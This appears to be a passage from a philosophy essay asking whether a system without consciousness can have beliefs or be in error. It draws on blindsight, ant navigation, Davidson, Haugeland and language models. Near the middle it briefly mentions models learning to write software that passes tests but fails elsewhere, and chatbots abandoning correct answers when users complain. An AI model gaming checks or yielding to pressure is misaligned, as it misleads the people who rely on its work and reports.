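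In another experiment, researchers asked GY whether a striped patch had *not* appeared in the upper or the lower part of his blind area. When the patch was at high contrast, he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him where it was (64%). The researchers concluded that the information was unconscious, because otherwise he would have used it to avoid the patch. Phillips suggests that GY was following a natural rule of choosing the place with the stronger signal unless he saw the patch there, in which case he would choose the other. Since GY hardly ever counts himself as seeing anything in his blind area, the rule would produce this mistake. Phillips also finds it odd that unconscious information could guide a slow, deliberate choice of where the patch was but not of where it wasn't.

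GY detects stationary things better when he chooses which of two periods contained them than when he answers yes or no, even after the researchers allow for his caution. This result is harder for Phillips to explain, because it suggests that GY's guesses draw on information he can't use in his reports. Phillips replies that GY's threshold may drift from trial to trial, which would make him look less sensitive in the yes-or-no task but wouldn't matter when he only has to pick the stronger of two signals. GY showed no such gap for moving things, as Phillips would expect.

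Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021) that Phillips can explain some of the studies but has trouble explaining several key findings together. They accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. They argue that in other cases awareness is clearly poorer than expected from the patient's visual sensitivity, and that a shift in someone's criterion may itself be a change in perception. But if blindsight only means having less awareness than one's performance suggests, it isn't a clear example of accuracy with no awareness at all.

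Much also depends on how researchers ask about awareness. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found the usual signs of blindsight in patient GR in two experiments, but a third suggested that this was not unconscious vision. According to *The nature of blindsight*, some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked to report "seeing" it. These findings favour Phillips, at least for the patients concerned. His view is less convincing as an account of every patient, because someone who really saw nothing would also report seeing nothing.

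### Masked pictures in healthy people

Experimenters can make a healthy person's vision almost as poor by briefly flashing a picture between two patterns that mask it. In Peters and Lau's informal survey, reported in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (2015), 94% of respondents said they believed in subliminal perception, but 64% thought nobody had convincingly demonstrated it.

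Peters and Lau designed a test that depends much less on how cautious people are. On each trial, a volunteer watched two masked displays. One contained a faint striped patch that leaned left or right, and the other had no patch. For each display, she had to say which way the patch leaned, and she had to bet on whichever answer she was more confident about. If she perceived the patch unconsciously, she should get its tilt right more than half the time, but her bets should be no better than chance, because answering about the patch would feel the same as answering about the display without one.

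None of the nine volunteers showed this pattern. As soon as they could tell which way the patch leaned, they could also bet on the right display more often than not. When they were right about the tilt 75% of the time, they bet on the display with the patch 68.6% of the time on average. Peters and Lau found a similar gap in a computer model that makes the best possible use of noisy information, so the gap need not be one between perception and awareness. The bet is harder because it involves the noise in both displays, not just the one with the patch.

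Other researchers have found slightly more evidence of unconscious perception. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, healthy people had to say which way two lines were misaligned, in a test that also avoided the problem of caution. They showed signs of unconscious perception when the lines appeared without a mask for at most 1.15 milliseconds, but the evidence was inconclusive, and the results with masks were unclear. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), Phillips argues that we should assume perception is conscious until someone shows otherwise. He takes findings like Peters and Lau's to support his position. Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos think the opposite assumption is the natural one.

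Peters and Lau treat good betting as a sign of consciousness, and they count even a vague hunch as conscious if it tracks whether the person is right. This may be reasonable for people, but it can't be a general test, because their computer model also bets well and nobody supposes that it is conscious. The model calculates how likely each of its two answers is to be correct and bets on the likelier one, which is a simple way of assessing its own accuracy. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* similarly argues that the ability to tell one stimulus from another doesn't prove that there is any experience, since machines can do it too.

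### Errors that people don't notice

The brain also seems to detect some mistakes without the person knowing. In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) asked fifteen students to look away from a circle that flashed on one side of a screen. A sudden flash attracts the eyes, so the students often looked towards it by mistake. At the end of each trial, they pressed a key if they thought they had done so.

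The students made errors they noticed on 7.4% of trials and errors they didn't notice on 11.2%, so they missed about 60% of their errors. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a burst of activity about 80 milliseconds after the eyes began to move the wrong way, and it was about equally strong whether or not the student noticed the error. A second wave, between 200 and 400 milliseconds, was much weaker when the student didn't notice. The students also slowed down after errors they had noticed, taking 349 milliseconds to start their next correct eye movement instead of the usual 323, but not after unnoticed ones (321).

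One common explanation for the early activity is that the brain compares the movement it has commanded with the movement the task requires. If so, something in the student's brain registers a mismatch that the student is unaware of. An assessor might therefore be able to make comparisons without consciousness.

However, the students may have noticed some errors and forgotten them, because they gave their reports at least a second after the flash. Their unnoticed errors were also slightly smaller than the noticed ones, and the students corrected them sooner, so awareness wasn't the only difference. Looking the wrong way is also more like the shopper's mistake with the margarine than the detective's mistake in his list, because the brain is checking an action against an instruction rather than a belief against the world.

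Researchers also disagree about whether the early signal shows unconscious error detection. Shalgi and Deouell (2013) question this in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* cites a meta-analysis which found that the signal's strength can vary with awareness, but argues that the signal still occurs when people are unaware of their errors. Perhaps the process that produces the signal sometimes then makes the person aware of the error, and is more likely to do so when the signal is strong.

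Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) reported the reverse in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*. They had people classify the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side, which always belonged to a different key. On a third of the trials, a mask replaced the middle letter. A participant then couldn't know the right answer, but if she pressed the key for the outer letters, she could know she was wrong. The 21 of 33 participants who were good at spotting these errors detected 81.6% of them. The later wave appeared, but the researchers found no early signal.

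That finding depends partly on which correct answers serve as the baseline. When the researchers compared these errors with correct answers to letters shown for 133 milliseconds, they found no early signal. When they used letters shown for 250 milliseconds, they found a small difference, which they attributed to differences between the two sets of correct answers. If their interpretation is right, the brain has at least two ways of detecting errors, and the one most closely tied to awareness can work without the other.

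In 2013, Lucie Charles and colleagues proposed that people have separate conscious and unconscious systems for checking their own performance. *Working Memory and Consciousness* reports their finding that people could tell better than chance when they had made an error, even under subliminal conditions. A later study found that people with schizophrenia were worse at conscious checking but not at unconscious checking. *Working Memory and Consciousness* concludes that we can't use people's judgements about their own performance to measure whether they consciously perceived something.

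This conflicts with Peters and Lau's method, which relies on such judgements. They could answer that anyone who can tell their right answers from their wrong ones is, by definition, conscious of something relevant. But defining the word that way leaves open whether she had any experience of the stimulus. Even if she had none, she was awake and deliberately reporting on her performance, so the experiment shows at most that part of an assessor's work can be unconscious.

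### Conscious people with unconscious states

The subjects in these experiments were all conscious people. GY sees normally in his left visual field. He understood what the experimenters wanted and chose his answers on purpose. So even the clearest case of blindsight couldn't show that an intentional zombie is possible.

If GY turned out to be faintly conscious of everything he guesses correctly, as Phillips argues, we would lose a famous example of accuracy without awareness, but this would not show that such accuracy is impossible. To show that, we would still need an argument that his guesses were accurate *because* he was conscious. His brain might also go through many unconscious states before producing a faint experience, and some of those states could still be right or wrong according to teleosemantics.

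### Ants on stilts

Desert ants, which may not be conscious at all, are a useful comparison. In Tunisia, they wander more than 100 metres in search of food and then run home in a straight line, which requires them to keep track of the direction and distance of their nest. They get the direction from the sky. Researchers suspected that they get the distance from their strides, and tested this by changing the length of the ants' legs.

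Researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from their nest to a feeder, and caught them there. They lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles as stilts, and shortened others' by removing the feet, or the feet and half the shin. Each ant then headed home with a piece of food along a parallel channel, and the researchers recorded where it stopped running straight and began pacing back and forth in search of the nest. They tested the altered ants again after the ants had walked from the nest to the feeder on their altered legs. Each group had 25 ants.

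| Legs | Median distance, legs altered at the feeder | Median distance, legs altered before setting out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 10.20 m | n/a |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Feet and half the shin removed | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The second set of distances shows that the stilts alone didn't make ants walk too far. An ant that used the same legs in both directions stopped in about the right place. It went wrong only when its strides home were longer or shorter than its strides out.

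The sizes of the errors fit this explanation less exactly. A normal ant takes strides of about 13.0 millimetres, so it needs about 770 to reach the feeder. If an ant with the shortest legs took the same number of strides, at about 8.6 millimetres each, it would travel 6.6 metres. An ant on stilts, with strides of 14.8 millimetres, would travel 11.4 metres, well short of the 15.30 metres that the researchers observed. They calculated a closer figure, 14.25 metres, by assuming that ants on stilts ran faster than the speed they had measured. According to The Company of Biologists, ants also judge distance by how the scene moves past their eyes as they walk.

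The researchers didn't need to decide whether ants are conscious to say that the ants on stilts overshot by about five metres. They knew where the nest should have been and where the ants began to search. They did have to assume that the ant's inner record represented distance. If it represented only the number of strides, it may have been accurate, just as Dretske's bacteria may have been right about magnetic north. But the ant combines the record with directions from the sky to find a straight way home after a winding journey, which makes sense only if the record represents how far the ant has gone.

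A philosopher who thinks content needs consciousness could say that ants are conscious, or that they only behave as if they had misjudged the distance. The experiment doesn't refute either claim. But if ants are conscious, she still has to explain what their experience adds, since the researchers predicted the direction of each group's error from its legs alone.

The ants' pacing shows that an ant responds when the nest isn't where it expected. It could do this without realising that it had made a mistake, or having any idea that its own estimate might be wrong. Ants with normal legs paced in the same way when they had run about the right distance, because the test channel had no nest entrance for them to find.

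## Must a believer be able to recognise that it could be mistaken?

Unlike the ants, the lighthouse keeper could have realised that he was wrong about when the lamp went out if a visitor had shown him that his clock was slow. Some philosophers hold that only a creature capable of this has beliefs, though they can still accept that an ant's record of the distance is inaccurate.

On this view, a believer must be able to assess its own beliefs. That might require a concept of error, a language or some stake in being right, and it isn't obvious that any of these requires consciousness.

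### Davidson's argument from surprise

The best-known argument comes from the inventor of Swampman. Davidson, in *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, traces the idea of error to communication. Without other people to communicate with, he thinks, we would have nothing on which to base the idea of being wrong, or of being right. He argued for this at more length in two essays, "Thought and Talk" (1975) and the later "Rational Animals". He uses "thought" for any attitude towards a claim, such as believing it, hoping that it is true or intending to make it true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

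1. Every thought depends on beliefs, so a creature without beliefs has no thoughts.
2. A creature with beliefs can be surprised about some things.
3. To be surprised, it must come to believe that one of its earlier beliefs was false.
4. So it must have the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false.
5. Only a creature with a language can have this concept.
6. So only a creature with a language has thoughts.

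Davidson explains surprise with the example of a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. The man might simply stop believing the coin is there, but Davidson says this wouldn't yet be surprise. The man is surprised only if he notices a contrast between what he used to believe and what he believes now. He then has a belief about a belief, namely that the earlier one was false.

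Florida State University's *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates the idea with the hammer orchid, whose lip looks so much like a female wasp that male wasps try to mate with it. If a man embraced a plant that looked like a woman, we could ask whether he took it for a woman, knew that it was a plant, or was too drunk to care. According to the notes, no such question arises for the wasp, which "just does what it does". A follower of Millikan could say that something in the wasp is false, because its response helped its ancestors only when there was a female in front of them. But Davidson could accept that and still deny that the wasp believes anything.

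The weak point of the first half of the argument is the move from changing one's mind to noticing that one was wrong. Plausibly, a believer must be able to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. But Davidson claims that any creature with the stock of beliefs that thinking requires must also sometimes judge that one of its own beliefs was incorrect. He doesn't explain why a creature couldn't keep replacing old beliefs with new ones without ever thinking about the old ones again.

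Davidson has a separate reason to doubt that animals have beliefs. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought we could rightly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. He asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree, and it is hard to know what would count as an answer. It is also unclear whether the dog can think of the oak as a tree, which would seem to require many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and burn. Davidson admits that these points suggest only that there can't be much thought without language.

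### Why language?

Davidson argues that talking to someone is enough to give a creature the concept of error. To disagree about whether a lamp went out at 3.10, two people have to be thinking about the same lamp, and each has to understand that whether it went out then doesn't depend on either of them. He also needs to show that only language could provide this understanding, but he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

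Davidson offers an analogy in place of an argument. A man bolted to the ground could tell which direction an object lay in, but not how far away it was. If he could move, he could sight the object from two places and work out the distance. Davidson thinks that, in a similar way, two creatures who respond to the same object and to each other's responses acquire the idea of how the object is in itself. He calls this triangulation.

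In a thought experiment from the Florida State notes, two monkeys scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other sees an example of a mistake. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but it could never realise that it had reacted wrongly.

The example works just as well against Davidson, because these monkeys scream but don't talk. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that nothing about triangulation seems to require speech rather than some other way of acting together. She also doubts that the idea of an objective world could come from triangulation, because the monkey must already take its companion to be part of the world outside it before it can treat the companion as a second observer.

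Machines can now take part in something that at least looks like triangulation. Davidson describes a learner who points and asks what something is, and a teacher who answers that it is a cormorant. Suppose someone sends a chatbot a photograph of a bird, it answers that the bird is a heron, and she tells it to look again at the hooked beak. If it then answers "a cormorant", she and the chatbot have both responded to the bird and to each other. Davidson would also require the chatbot to think of her as someone with her own view of a shared world, and we can't tell from the exchange whether it does.

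### Could an unconscious machine be surprised?

The argument does not directly require phenomenal consciousness. Davidson says that a surprised person must be "aware" of a contrast, but he explains this awareness as a belief about a belief, and he denies that all thinking is self-conscious. His requirement applies to the creature and not to each of its beliefs, so the keeper can go on believing while asleep that his lamp burns paraffin. Davidson also thinks that people interpret each other's speech mostly without conscious reasoning. When a friend accidentally says the wrong name, for example, we often silently correct it without noticing.

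Three imaginary machines each keep a list of what is in a pocket. The first has "coin" on its list, finds the pocket empty and deletes the entry. It has corrected an error but keeps no record of it. The second sounds an alarm whenever the list doesn't match the pocket's contents, which is closer to being startled than to being surprised. The third keeps the old entry and marks it as false. It then traces the entry to a faulty scale and stops relying on four other entries from the same scale.

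Only the third machine represents a difference between how it took things to be and how they were. Someone who thinks all content depends on consciousness will say that its list doesn't really represent anything unless a conscious being uses it, but that objection applies to content in machines generally. If the machine can represent the coin, nothing further seems to prevent it from representing its own earlier entry about the coin.

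Language models that write software do something similar. A model may write that a function is in a certain file, open the file and find that the function isn't there. It may then write that it was mistaken and look elsewhere. It can compare its earlier statement with the file because the statement is still in the text it is working from. The words "I was mistaken" are weak evidence that the model has a concept of error, because it learned to write from text in which people often say such things. It would be better evidence if the model then checked everything it had inferred from the false statement, and experiments on how well models monitor their own accuracy are better evidence still.

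The same difficulty arises with animals. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who grows up alone and has no language. Arthur heats a new kind of metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it won't bend. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then suddenly leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur has beliefs if he is surprised, but accuses Weiss of assuming this in the way he tells the story. Davidson's requirement is hard to use as a test because he doesn't say what a creature without language could do to convince him that it was surprised.

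Davidson doesn't think something has beliefs just because they are an observer's best explanation of its behaviour. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might say that a missile turns left because it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning will help. She may have no better explanation, but Davidson thinks she is wrong. In his view, the missile turns because the people who built it had that desire and those beliefs, and its own behaviour isn't rich enough to be a thinker's.

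A language model's behaviour is far more varied than a missile's, and its developers have no opinion on most of the questions it answers. But the people who wrote its training text did have opinions, so someone could argue that when the model says cormorants have hooked beaks, the belief that explains its answer belongs to a birdwatcher. That explanation is less convincing when the model finds an error in a file that nobody else has read. Davidson declined to say whether computers can think, or whether their origin is all that prevents them from thinking.

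### What counts as having the concept of belief?

Roskies argues that Davidson's argument appears to succeed only because "the concept of belief" can mean several things. For the argument to work, the phrase must mean the same thing when he says that every believer has the concept and when he says that having the concept requires language. She considers three meanings and finds that on each, at least one of these claims is false or unsupported.

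| What "having the concept of belief" means | Does every believer have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that someone's belief can be false, well enough to pass the Sally and Anne test | No, if children acquire it at about four | No, if infants already have it |
| Grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Perhaps | No |
| Attributing states that represent the world to oneself or others | Davidson gives no good reason to think so | Probably not, though the evidence is less clear |

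Young children pose a problem for the most demanding meaning. A child of two or three can say "I think the ball is under the bed", and nearly everyone would agree that she believes it. But on the usual view she won't pass the Sally and Anne test of false belief until she is about four. Some psychologists think this test is too hard for other reasons, and that infants of fifteen months pass a version that needs no words. If they are right, children understand false belief before they can say much. On either view, one half of Davidson's argument fails.

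For the least demanding meaning, Roskies relies on experiments about surprise, which Davidson himself offered as the mark of having the concept. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants saw either two toys or only one, and they looked longer when there was only one. Psychologists have found the same pattern in monkeys, which never learn to talk. Roskies concludes that creatures without language can register that the world isn't as they took it to be.

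Davidson could reply that the infants were startled, not surprised. Looking longer shows that something in the infant responded to a mismatch, but not that she judged her earlier belief to be false, since the brain can respond to errors that a person never notices. But on Roskies's account, the infant needs to form an image of what is behind the screen, compare it with what she sees, and trust what she sees over the image. Roskies thinks that this already amounts to distinguishing belief from reality.

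If Roskies is right about how little the concept of belief requires, an unconscious machine could easily have it. A program with a camera could store a picture of two toys, compare it with a new picture showing only one, and rely on the new picture. If Davidson requires a more demanding concept, he has to explain how two-year-olds can have beliefs without it.

The third meaning raises the question of what animals know about one another's minds. Roskies cites an experiment in which low-ranking primates approached food near a dominant male only when he couldn't see it. They seem to keep track of what he has seen, although there is less evidence that they understand false beliefs. She also acknowledges uncertainty about the infant studies. The infants might attribute something simpler than a belief to other people, and in unpublished work the psychologist Susan Carey questions how researchers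 have interpreted some of the evidence for such attitudes in creatures without language.

### Keeping track of beliefs without the idea of truth

A creature might keep track of other people's beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be false. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, compares beliefs with maps. Imagine a woman in Bielefeld who can follow a map but has no idea why maps work. She can tell a good map from a bad one by whether it gets her to the university, but she can't explain that the good one works because it represents the city correctly.

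Someone could be like this about beliefs. She could predict that Sally, having put the marble in the basket, will look for it there, without ever thinking that Sally has got something wrong. Butterfill calls this mindreading and contrasts it with interpreting, in which someone appeals to how a belief represents the world to explain why a person *should* act in a certain way. Only interpreting requires an understanding of truth and falsity.

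Butterfill thinks Davidson is describing interpreters, while Daniel Dennett, who holds that awareness of beliefs requires no concepts, is describing mindreaders. If so, an animal or a program that predicts where Sally will look might not have the concept of error that Davidson has in mind. Davidson can then discount some of the evidence about animals and infants, but this doesn't help him show that believers need the concept. The woman who only mindreads seems to have many beliefs, including one about where Sally will go.

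### Burge's objection

Burge argues that Davidson, like P. F. Strawson, Gareth Evans and Quine, demands too much intellect of perceivers. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he spends about 130 pages criticising the four for "hyper-intellectualizing" perception. If they were right, he argues, many animals and young children would not perceive the things around them.

Burge replies that a creature can meet the conditions for perceiving things without representing those conditions. Someone's visual system follows certain principles when it keeps a man's apparent height constant as he walks away, but it doesn't represent those principles, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws.

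This criticism is about perception, and Davidson's argument is about belief. Burge says that perception doesn't involve concepts or complete propositions, so someone could agree with him about what it takes to see a tree and with Davidson about what it takes to believe that the tree is an oak. But the objection can be extended to belief. The keeper's belief about when the lamp went out is false if it went out at some other time. His belief must have this truth condition, but it doesn't follow that he must be able to think about truth conditions.

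Davidson would answer that unless a creature grasps the difference between being right and being wrong, we describe its responses as right or wrong only for our own convenience. That would be a good answer if nothing else could make a state inaccurate, but on Burge's account of perception, and on teleosemantic accounts of content, a state can be inaccurate even if the creature doesn't grasp that difference.

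### Contact with the world

Giannakidou and Mari (2024) apply a similar requirement directly to language models. In *The Human and the Mechanical*, they argue that ChatGPT has no beliefs because it can't make a veridicality judgment, their term for a speaker's assessment of whether something is true. Their evidence comes from how people choose their words. Someone who says "It's raining" fully commits herself to that being true. If she says "It must be raining", she is usually inferring it from other evidence, such as wet umbrellas, and she wouldn't normally say it while watching the rain through a window. If she says "It might be raining", she commits herself only to not having ruled it out.

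They hold that such a judgment has two ingredients. One is evidence about the world. The other is the speaker's own point of view, which includes her desires, expectations and prejudices. They write the result as a measure:

μ(p | C ∩ B)

Here p is the claim, C is the content of the evidence, B is the speaker's beliefs and preferences, and μ is how likely she takes the claim to be, given C and B. Suppose two people read the same online report that a bridge is closed. They have the same C but differ in B. The first trusts the website and sets μ at 0.9, while the second thinks the site makes things up and sets it at 0.3.

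According to Giannakidou and Mari, ChatGPT has a great deal of C in the form of text, but no B. They add that it has no access to the world the text is about, so the closest it could come to an idea of truth is whatever occurs most often in its data. They conclude that it can't form beliefs, even false ones, or deceive anyone on purpose.

Part of their case starts from Aristotle's notion of *logos*, the capacity for language and reason, which they say an inanimate machine lacks by definition. Someone who thinks a machine might have beliefs doesn't have to accept this. The claims about evidence and preferences are more interesting because we can compare them with what machines do.

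The claim about evidence fits a program that only continues text, but many current systems also accept images, search the web, run programs and read the results. Giannakidou and Mari point out that wet streets are a good reason to think it has rained, although the neighbours may have left the water running. Suppose a system with a camera photographs a wet street and reports that it must have rained. It withdraws the report after a second picture shows a running hose and a dry road beyond it. Its answer now depends on the street as well as on what people usually write about wet streets.

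Searle would say that the camera only gives the system more symbols to process. But light from the street reaches a person's brain as nerve signals, so he would need to explain why nerve signals put her in contact with the street when the camera's signals don't do the same for the system. Some philosophers would say the difference is consciousness, and others the history or function of the signals. Either way, the machine would be missing something other than a connection to the world.

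Even a program that handles only text has an indirect connection to the world. A man who has never been to Montreal can believe that it is in Canada because he read it in a book whose writer had evidence or relied on someone who did. But he has seen other cities and learned many of his words by seeing what they refer to, and a text-only program has done neither. So the comparison shows that a belief about a place can rest entirely on testimony, but not that all of someone's beliefs could.

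Besides training a model to predict what people are likely to write, developers can have it attempt a calculation or a piece of software, check the result automatically, and reward it only if the sum is right or the software works. Success then no longer depends simply on how common an answer is, so the model gets no reward for repeating an error that appears a thousand times in the training text. It may still learn to satisfy the check without getting the right answer, for example by writing software that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. Students can likewise learn to please an examiner, and in both cases what they learn depends on how well the test measures correctness.

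Giannakidou and Mari's requirement that a believer have personal preferences is harder to justify, partly because of one of their own examples. A speaker who hates Russian novelists and wishes that her friend Ariadne had never read *War and Peace* can still truthfully say that Ariadne read it, if she knows this to be so. Her feelings about the book play no part in that judgment. Preferences matter when she calls *War and Peace* a masterpiece, but someone could lack opinions of that kind and still have beliefs about who has read what.

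B also includes the background beliefs a person uses to decide which sources to trust. A believer does need these, but a machine can meet this part of the requirement if it can record which websites have been wrong and discount what they publish. Developers train a machine to favour some answers over others, but that isn't enough to show that it has no point of view of its own, because people also get many of their own preferences from outside sources, such as their genes and upbringing.

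### Caring about being right

Giannakidou and Mari borrow some of their argument from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. In his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the ability to calculate, and computers are extremely good at it. Judgment, for Smith, is deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A system capable of judgment would have to distinguish things in the world from its representations of them and care about the difference.

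The first of these conditions resembles Davidson's concept of error, and the machine that marks its old entry as false begins to meet it. The second is much more demanding and seems too demanding for belief. A man who spreads gossip without caring whether it is true may have terrible judgment, but he still believes that there is coffee in his cup. Smith can accept this, because he is asking what good judgment requires and what we can safely entrust to machines. His conclusion doesn't show that a system without judgment has no beliefs.

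The philosopher John Haugeland, Dennett's co-author on intentionality, thought caring was more basic. He said the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells a story he used to discuss understanding language. A man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and decides to rescue it with a hook on a rope. The hook catches on a rock. When he pulls it loose, he falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To follow the story, a reader has to work out what Khoja wrongly believes and why he is pleased.

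Current language models can usually explain stories like this and work out what "it" refers to in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". Haugeland thought some understanding needs more than this kind of common sense. According to the Lancaster notes, a computer has no sense of self, so nothing that happens can make it feel enlarged or diminished. A model might therefore explain Khoja's pride perfectly without ever having anything to be proud of itself.

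Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies this to language models. He reads "giving a damn" as caring about the world and being able to take responsibility, and argues that understanding is impossible without these. On this reading, a developer couldn't add care to a model that already understood language, because a model without care wouldn't understand anything.

In later work, Haugeland argued that objectivity requires commitment. Suppose an inspector finds one record that the lamp failed at 3.10 and another that it failed at 3.20. If she takes both records to be about the lamp, she can't accept both. She has to look for the mistake, perhaps by checking the clocks, and if she can't find one, she may have to question her own methods. Someone who copied down both times and saw no problem wouldn't be treating them as claims about a single event. Haugeland thought that people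 can be right or wrong about something outside themselves only because they refuse to accept impossible results.

A machine could do much of what the inspector does. A program could detect the conflict, look for a third record, and withhold the time until it had found the faulty clock. A chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as the user complains, as chatbots have often done, is much less committed to the facts than such a program. But it seems that better training could reduce this fault, and people also give in to pressure.

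Responsibility is more difficult. Epoché Magazine (2023), drawing on Haugeland, warns that we have already given grave responsibilities, such as translating asylum petitions and dispatching police, to algorithms that can't be responsible for anything. When a translation error gets someone deported, the program can produce an apology, but it loses nothing and has no standing to make amends. A system might one day keep track of the harm it had caused, repair what it could and act differently afterwards. Whether that would be taking responsibility or only imitating it depends on whether responsibility requires the outcome to matter to the system.

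To say that a system has a stake in an outcome might mean only that the outcome can be good or bad for it. Drought is bad for a plant whether or not the plant feels anything. A machine that had to find its own power and repair its own parts might have a stake of this kind. A program that trades shares probably doesn't, because its owner loses the money when it makes a bad trade.

But if giving a damn means minding how things turn out, as a person minds being deported, then it probably requires consciousness. Anyone who thinks that believing requires giving a damn in this sense would have to deny that any unconscious machine has beliefs. They would also need to explain what minding adds to a belief that hardly matters to anyone, such as the keeper's belief that there was a spoon in his kitchen drawer.

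## Which accounts of belief let a non-conscious system believe?

Suppose the old keeper's lighthouse is now automatic. A computer runs the lamp, watches it through a camera, writes the log and answers the coastguard's questions. Its clock is ten minutes slow, so when the lamp fails at 3.20, the computer logs the failure at 3.10. The power company then reports a brief cut at 3.20. The computer rules this out as the cause because its log shows that the lamp was already dark. Assume there is nothing it is like to be this computer. Does it falsely believe that the lamp failed at 3.10?

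Whether a non-conscious system can believe depends on what a belief is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that researchers often leave their assumptions about this unstated, which helps explain why well-informed people reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

### Accounts that don't mention experience

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and has the right effects. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) uses Jerry Fodor's version, on which beliefs are states that can be true or false, cause things, and largely fit common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires.

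The computer's record of 3.10 causes it to rule out the power cut, as we would ordinarily expect of someone who thought the lamp had failed at 3.10 and wanted to find out why. The difficult condition is that the record must be able to be true or false. It can be if teleosemantics is right about content, but if Searle is right, it can be only in the derived sense in which a map can. So representationalism doesn't itself require consciousness for belief, but the theory of content a representationalist chooses may.

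Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply Fodor's conditions to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with software for remembering and planning. In one experiment, researchers put such agents in a simulated village called Smallville. Each agent kept a file, in English, of its observations and plans. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in the file count as beliefs because they are true or false and shape what the agent does. An opponent could reply that these sentences, like those in the keeper's logbook, have only derived content. The argument therefore works only if derived content is enough for belief, or if the agent has other states with content of their own.

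Behavioural dispositionalists define belief by what someone tends to do. Ruth Barcan Marcus holds, roughly, that a person believes something if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The computer fits this account well, because ruling out the power cut would be a good way to find the fault if the lamp really had failed at 3.10.

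Consciousness could still matter to belief if desire requires it. Some philosophers think that to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. Someone who combined this view with Stalnaker's definition would have to say that the computer has no desires and therefore no beliefs. Most dispositionalists think of desire as a tendency to act, so they don't face this problem.

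Ned Block's imagined machine, Blockhead, is a harder case for accounts that tie belief to behaviour. It holds sensible conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. If only outward behaviour matters, Blockhead seems to believe what it says. Many people find this absurd, which suggests that how a machine produces its answers matters too. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't literally Blockheads, since they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

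Functionalists define a belief by its role in a larger system, including what causes it and how it interacts with other states. Whether they can attribute beliefs to an unconscious computer depends on how they describe this role. If they take it from everyday platitudes, such as that people who see a lamp go out usually come to believe that it is out, the computer could have beliefs. But some functionalists take the role from the science of human psychology. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes one such theory, by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. On their theory, people acquire beliefs automatically, evidence against a belief puts them in an unpleasant state that motivates them, and a belief grows stronger over time if nothing disturbs it. The lighthouse computer's record has none of these features. Critics call such theories chauvinistic because they would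 also deny beliefs to intelligent aliens whose minds worked differently from ours.

Daniel Dennett's account starts from a method of prediction that he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program usually can't follow its calculations, but she can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". As Shevlin explains, he thought the method works because there are real patterns in behaviour that we would miss without it, so he didn't mean that beliefs are just useful fictions.

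The method also works trivially on a thermometer, since we could say that it believes the room is at 19 degrees and wants to tell us. Dennett excluded such cases by requiring that treating something as a believer explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermometer fails this test, but the lighthouse computer probably passes, because one false belief about the time explains its log entry, its answer to the coastguard and its mistake about the power cut. Davidson also tied belief to interpretation, but he would ask whether the computer understands that it could be wrong.

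### Belief as a pattern that includes experience

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on the details of her brain. For a strict behaviourist, those facts are what she does and would do. Schwitzgebel also includes what she would think and feel.

His example is a woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She is disposed to act in certain ways, such as refusing to wear them, to have certain experiences, such as revulsion when she sees a pair, and to make certain inferences, such as that a friend who buys them has poor taste. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. She may say nothing to a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair, and she might wear them herself to put off an unwanted suitor.

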